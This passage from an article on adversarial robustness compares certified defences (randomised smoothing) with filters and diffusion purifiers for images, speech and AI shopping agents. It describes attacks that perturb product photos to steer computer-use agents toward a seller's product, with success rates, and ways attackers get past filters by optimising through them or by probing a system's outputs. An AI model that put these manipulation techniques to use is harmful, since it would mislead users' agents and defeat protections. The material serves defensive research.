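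On ImageNet their system certified 60.6 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, 48.0 per cent at 1.0 and 17.0 per cent at 2.0, all below the *DensePure* results. In the same comparison, a fixed noise level of 0.5 did slightly better at the two smaller radii, with 64.4 and 52.4 per cent, but could certify nothing at 2.0. The method's advantage is that one system covers the whole range of radii. On CIFAR-10 it took 22.6 seconds per image with 10,000 copies, against 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

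*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network around each image. It reports certification almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

*LipNeXt* (2026) instead uses networks of up to a billion parameters whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. The resulting guarantees need no sampling and have no chance of error. The paper argues that even the usual 0.1 per cent risk of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. For most image classifiers, this risk seems small compared with the share of images that receive no useful certificate.

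### How the radii compare with the usual budgets

If an attacker may change each of d colour values by ε, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation can reach ε√d. The example radius of 0.64 therefore covers much less than the standard ℓ∞ budget, especially for large images:

| | CIFAR-10 | 224 by 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 length allowed by 8/255 | 1.7 | 12.2 |
| ℓ∞ budget fully covered by R = 0.64 | 2.9/255 | 0.4/255 |

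Sun and colleagues certified 8.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, which is large enough to cover the whole ℓ∞ budget. The best adversarially trained networks keep about 75 per cent accuracy under attack. However, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so the smoothed classifier may withstand many ℓ∞ attacks that its certificate doesn't cover.

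The gap cannot currently be closed for large photographs. Proving robustness within a radius of 12.2 using 100,000 noisy copies would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a colour value.

The guarantee is much more useful for the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 63.0 per cent there with an unchanged classifier, and 65.5 per cent after a little extra training on denoised images. DiffPure, which has no certificate, kept 70.00 per cent accuracy under the attack by Du and colleagues.

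Kassis and colleagues object that certificates take too much computation and don't cover changes that exceed the certified radius but are still invisible to people. These problems limit the uses of smoothing, but the proof still holds within the radius.

### The difference from random filters without a proof

Designers of the earlier random filters relied on attackers failing to find a single perturbation that worked for most of the random draws. In randomised smoothing, the defender averages over the draws and proves a limit on how far the average can move. Computing this proof, called a certificate, requires no attack, so gradient masking, which Liu and Wei found in diffusion purifiers, can't inflate the robustness it certifies.

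The guarantee also doesn't depend on keeping the design secret. The ideal vote over all possible noise is a fixed function, and an attacker may know everything about it. But a real system only estimates that vote from samples of noise, so it must draw fresh noise for every image, as a diffusion purifier does.

### What the proof does to the symptom argument

Denoised smoothing is the strongest counterexample to the prediction that attackers will always get past a filter while the cause of the vulnerability remains. Carlini and colleagues' system leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, yet for 71.1 per cent of the ImageNet images they tested, it certifies that no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the ideal vote. Each certificate has about a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

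They achieved this without knowing whether the classifier is fragile because of non-robust features, superposition or something else. A defence can therefore work without an explanation of the vulnerability, at least for small ℓ2 perturbations and with thousands of classifications per certificate. It doesn't even require the perturbation to be foreign to the picture, because the denoiser's task is to remove noise that the defender added.

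Because the theorem holds for every function f, it would be true under any theory of why networks are fragile, so it cannot explain adversarial examples. A high pA shows that the denoiser and classifier together classify consistently under random noise, but it does not show why the classifier alone fails on a tiny, carefully chosen change.

Xiao and colleagues do offer a theory of why the denoiser helps. They prove that an ideal diffusion model, given an attacked image x_adv, returns a natural image x with a probability proportional to

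p(x) · exp( −‖x − x_adv‖² / 2σ² ),

where p(x) is how common x is among natural images. Suppose two equally common images lie at distances of 1 and 3 from the attacked one. With σ = 1, the model is about 55 times as likely to return the nearer image. If most natural images near the attacked one belong to the right class, the vote will probably be right.

This explains how a model of natural images can make up for a fragile classifier, but not why the classifier is fragile. It also describes an ideal model, and Kassis and colleagues showed that attackers can mislead a real one. The certificate avoids that problem because it depends only on how the actual denoiser and classifier label the noisy copies.

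## What filters are worth against attackers who do not know them

A certificate can take thousands of classifications per image, which is too much computation for many systems. Defenders of ordinary filters can make the more modest argument that many attackers will never study the filter, even if those who do will often get past it. Anyone can download an open model and compute perturbations against it, but the filter runs on somebody else's server. If the filter stops most of these attacks and does little harm to clean inputs, it may be worth installing even though it does not explain adversarial examples.

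In the early ImageNet experiments and the tests on small-device networks, the attacker did not know about the filter, but the attacks also did not account for any image processing at all. Attackers on the web have good reason to account for it, because websites routinely shrink and compress uploaded pictures.

### Agents that shop

A computer-use agent is a model that looks at a screen and clicks for a user. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, attacked such agents through a product photo. In their scenario, a seller alters the photo by at most 8/255 and uploads it to a shop, which shows it beside four competing products. The attack, called PRAC, draws the model's attention to that photo so that the agent picks the product. The seller controls neither the photo's position nor which products appear beside it, so one perturbation has to work in many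 arrangements.

They then compressed the attacked images with JPEG at quality 75. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent chose the seller's product:

| Model | No attack | Attack | Attack, then JPEG | Attack that allows for JPEG, then JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
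| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

An agent choosing at random among five products would pick the seller's 20 per cent of the time, so JPEG removed nearly all of the unaware attack's effect. Including a smooth approximation of JPEG in the attack restored part of that effect, but on every model the informed attack remained much weaker than the original attack without JPEG. Seip and Hein doubt that JPEG is a practical defence, partly because it may spoil small text that the agent has to read, though they did not measure that loss. They also ruled out diffusion purifiers because these are untested on screens and too slow for an agent that looks at a new screen at every step.

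### A purifier for shop pages

Lin, Guo and colleagues ran the missing test in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026). Their agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, has to choose the product named in the search box from a page of five. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255. This is eight times the usual limit and the change is visible, but people still recognised the products. The attacker knows the model but not the filter, and designs the perturbation to survive random compression, resizing, noise and blur.

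A stronger setting of a filter usually stops more attacks but also spoils more clean inputs, so Lin and colleagues matched filters by how much they lowered accuracy on clean inputs. Their purifier, a fast version of Divide-and-Conquer with 4 denoising steps instead of 200, lowered it by 3.0 points. They set JPEG, bit-depth reduction and added noise to lower it as much as possible without exceeding 3.0 points. On 60 attacked pages, the agent chose correctly 85.0 per cent of the time with the purifier and at most 40.0 per cent with any of the simple filters. The gap was about as large on a second model.

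JPEG did so badly because the attacker had prepared for compression. Against PRAC at 8/255 on the same pages, JPEG and blur left the agent at least 95 per cent accurate. The purifier's advantage would also be smaller on a site that processes photos itself. After Lin and colleagues halved the resolution of the attacked photos, compressed them and enlarged them, accuracy was 90.8 per cent with the purifier and at most 68.3 per cent with the simple filters.

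They then let the attacker optimise through each filter:

| Filter | Clean cost | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| added noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| purifier with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The purifier's 87.5 per cent comes from a wider set of attacks than the 85.0 per cent above, and with a sample of 60 pages the difference means little. Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' results against informed attackers as upper bounds on accuracy. Their attack took 60 steps with two random draws at each. When they ran it for 180 steps and added a restart, a simpler purifier's accuracy fell by another 15 points. They did not report this check for the purifier with more noise, so 80.8 per cent is the least reliable figure in the table.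 DiffPure's accuracy also fell a long way once attackers had better gradients. On the other hand, Lin and colleagues' attacker optimised for the exact page the agent would see, which a real seller could rarely do.

### Small text and slow votes

Most diffusion models for purification work at a fixed size, here 256 by 256 pixels, and the official version of Divide-and-Conquer shrinks every image to fit. Lin and colleagues measured the effect on TextVQA, a set of questions about photographs that contain writing. Shrinking the photographs lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points, compared with 4.0 points when they cut each photograph into overlapping tiles and purified the tiles at full size.

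Shrinking a photograph from 1,024 to 256 pixels wide reduces a letter 16 pixels wide to 4 pixels, too few to tell many letters apart. The purifier can generate a plausible letter but cannot reliably recover the original. Tests on classifiers would hardly reveal this problem, because a dog that fills the picture is still recognisable at 256 pixels. On the shop pages, where the agent decides mainly from the photos, shrinking them lowered its score by 16.5 points.

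The 4.0-point loss also depends on purifying each photograph 20 times and taking the most common answer, as Lin and colleagues did. Averaging the scores of four copies lost 10.8 points. One copy took 1.41 seconds on a fast processor, so 20 in a row would take about 28 seconds. The shop pages needed four copies, at about a second each. Seip and Hein's objection about delay therefore still applies to agents that read text, but is weaker for a single purchase.

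### Speech and text

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) applied filters to speech recognition. It transcribes a recording before and after filtering and rejects it if the two transcripts differ too much, an approach similar to feature squeezing for images. The attackers in its tests did not know about the filters. Against three attacks designed to produce a chosen phrase, each of five filters distinguished attacked recordings from clean ones at least 95 per cent of the time.

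Informed attackers reduced three of the filters (resampling, rounding and damping certain frequencies) to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. One of them, linear predictive coding, treats each sample of the sound wave as a weighted sum of the 20 before it plus a remainder:

x(n) = Σₖ aₖ · x(n − k) + e(n).

The filter keeps the weights aₖ, which reflect the shape of the speaker's vocal tract, and replaces the remainder e(n) with noise. A perturbation therefore gets through only if it changes the weights, which also changes the speech sounds. Hussain and colleagues defeated both filters with the one attack method they tested, but the perturbations had to be more than 25 times as large as those needed against an undefended recogniser, and they were clearly audible.

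*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 filters on systems that identify a speaker. Most failed against attackers who knew about them, though some audio codecs resisted BPDA. That could be because the attack was weak. In the WaveGuard tests, BPDA with its simplest approximation of the filter also failed against linear predictive coding, and a more accurate approximation worked better.

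Purifiers can remove the faint traces of synthesis that detectors use to recognise fake speech. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore purify each recording lightly at first, then strongly if the light purification changes the detector's score a lot. They measure the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. On one detector, an attack made without knowledge of the defence raised this rate from 1.2 to 61.9 per cent, and the defence reduced it to 4.3 per cent.

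An informed attacker raised it again to 25.0 per cent by keeping the movement of the score just below the threshold. The share of attacked recordings that the defence flagged fell from 93 to 33 per cent. Simply rounding the values of the sound wave did better, at 16.7 per cent. The comparison probably favours the purifier, because the attack used BPDA with its simplest stand-in, which suits rounding but had proved weak against diffusion purifiers of images. The adaptive purifier did slightly better than every other filter on a second detector.

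Filters also exist for text. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, count three diffusion-style denoising defences for text classifiers and one for models that handle both images and text. Text consists of separate words and characters, so budgets and results for images do not apply directly to it.

### How long a filter stays secret

A filter's strength might serve as the replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs' principle allows. Lin and colleagues tested this with JPEG at quality 20 on the TextVQA photographs, at 8/255. Accuracy was 66.9 per cent against attacks prepared for qualities of 60 to 95, and 57.1 per cent after they added an attack prepared for qualities of 10 to 95. The attacker prepared for a wider range without ever learning the setting. JPEG still kept most of its benefit, because accuracy without any filter was 22.8 per cent.

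*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a similar limit for Magika, a model that reads only selected bytes of each file. Secretly changing which bytes it reads made attacks computed on the published model much less likely to work. But almost every attack succeeded once the attacker made larger changes than the model was trained on.

Keeping a filter secret helps least when outsiders can try the system. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an attack that starts from a large perturbation that already fools the system, then shrinks it while checking that the answer stays wrong. The attack needs only the system's final answers, which come from f∘g, so it adapts to the filter even if the attacker doesn't know the filter exists. A seller who can subscribe to a shopping agent could test photos this way before uploading one. This might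 take a great many tries, though. Chen and Zhao's group found that most random audio filters still resisted informed attackers who saw only the system's outputs.

A secret filter is therefore most reasonable inside an organisation, where few outsiders can submit inputs and the owner can limit and log their attempts. The owner also needs a different kind of defence ready for when attackers learn about the filter, since Wang and colleagues found that similar defences tend to share weaknesses.

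### Repeated attempts

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that designers should avoid randomness where they can. An attacker who can resubmit the same input to a randomised defence, such as a diffusion purifier, needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance, 20 independent attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. A fixed filter always returns the same result for the same input, so the attacker has to compute a new perturbation after each failure.

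How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to get past a voice login needs only one success. A dishonest seller wants many customers' agents to choose wrongly, and if the filter fails on 5 per cent of visits, the seller's photo misleads the agents on 5 per cent of visits, however often it appears.

*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) recommends the opposite for spam filters and intrusion detectors, where adding randomness in both training and use improved robustness. The two positions are compatible because randomness makes it harder to predict which features a detector relies on, but also helps an attacker who can keep trying.

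### Weighing protection against clean cost and delay

Let q be the share of inputs that carry an attack, G the accuracy a filter gains on those inputs, and C its clean cost. The filter prevents more errors than it causes if

q · G > (1 − q) · C.

In Lin and colleagues' shop, the prepared attacks steered the undefended agent to the wrong product on 61.7 per cent of pages, so its accuracy on those pages was at most 38.3 per cent. The purifier raised that to 85.0 per cent, a gain of at least 46.7 points, but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 points. It therefore improves overall accuracy if more than about 6 per cent of pages carry such an attack. If a purchase steered by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the purifier reduces overall harm once about 0.6 per cent of pages are attacked. JPEG compression lowered clean accuracy by the same amount but may have gained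 as little as 1.7 points on attacked pages, in which case it would improve overall accuracy only if nearly two thirds of pages carried an attack.

The loss of accuracy on clean inputs is uncertain. On a second set of pages it was 1.0 point, which would lower the purifier's threshold from 6 to about 2 per cent. The purifier reduced accuracy more on photographs with text, so an owner should measure the loss on the system's own inputs.

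The delay a filter adds should be judged separately. Four seconds per page adds two minutes to a task in which an agent visits 30 pages. Kayhan and Yan's defence takes 8 to 15 seconds for an ordinary recording and 31 to 52 seconds for an attacked one. That is acceptable for checking a voice message before a bank acts on it, but far too slow for screening a live call.
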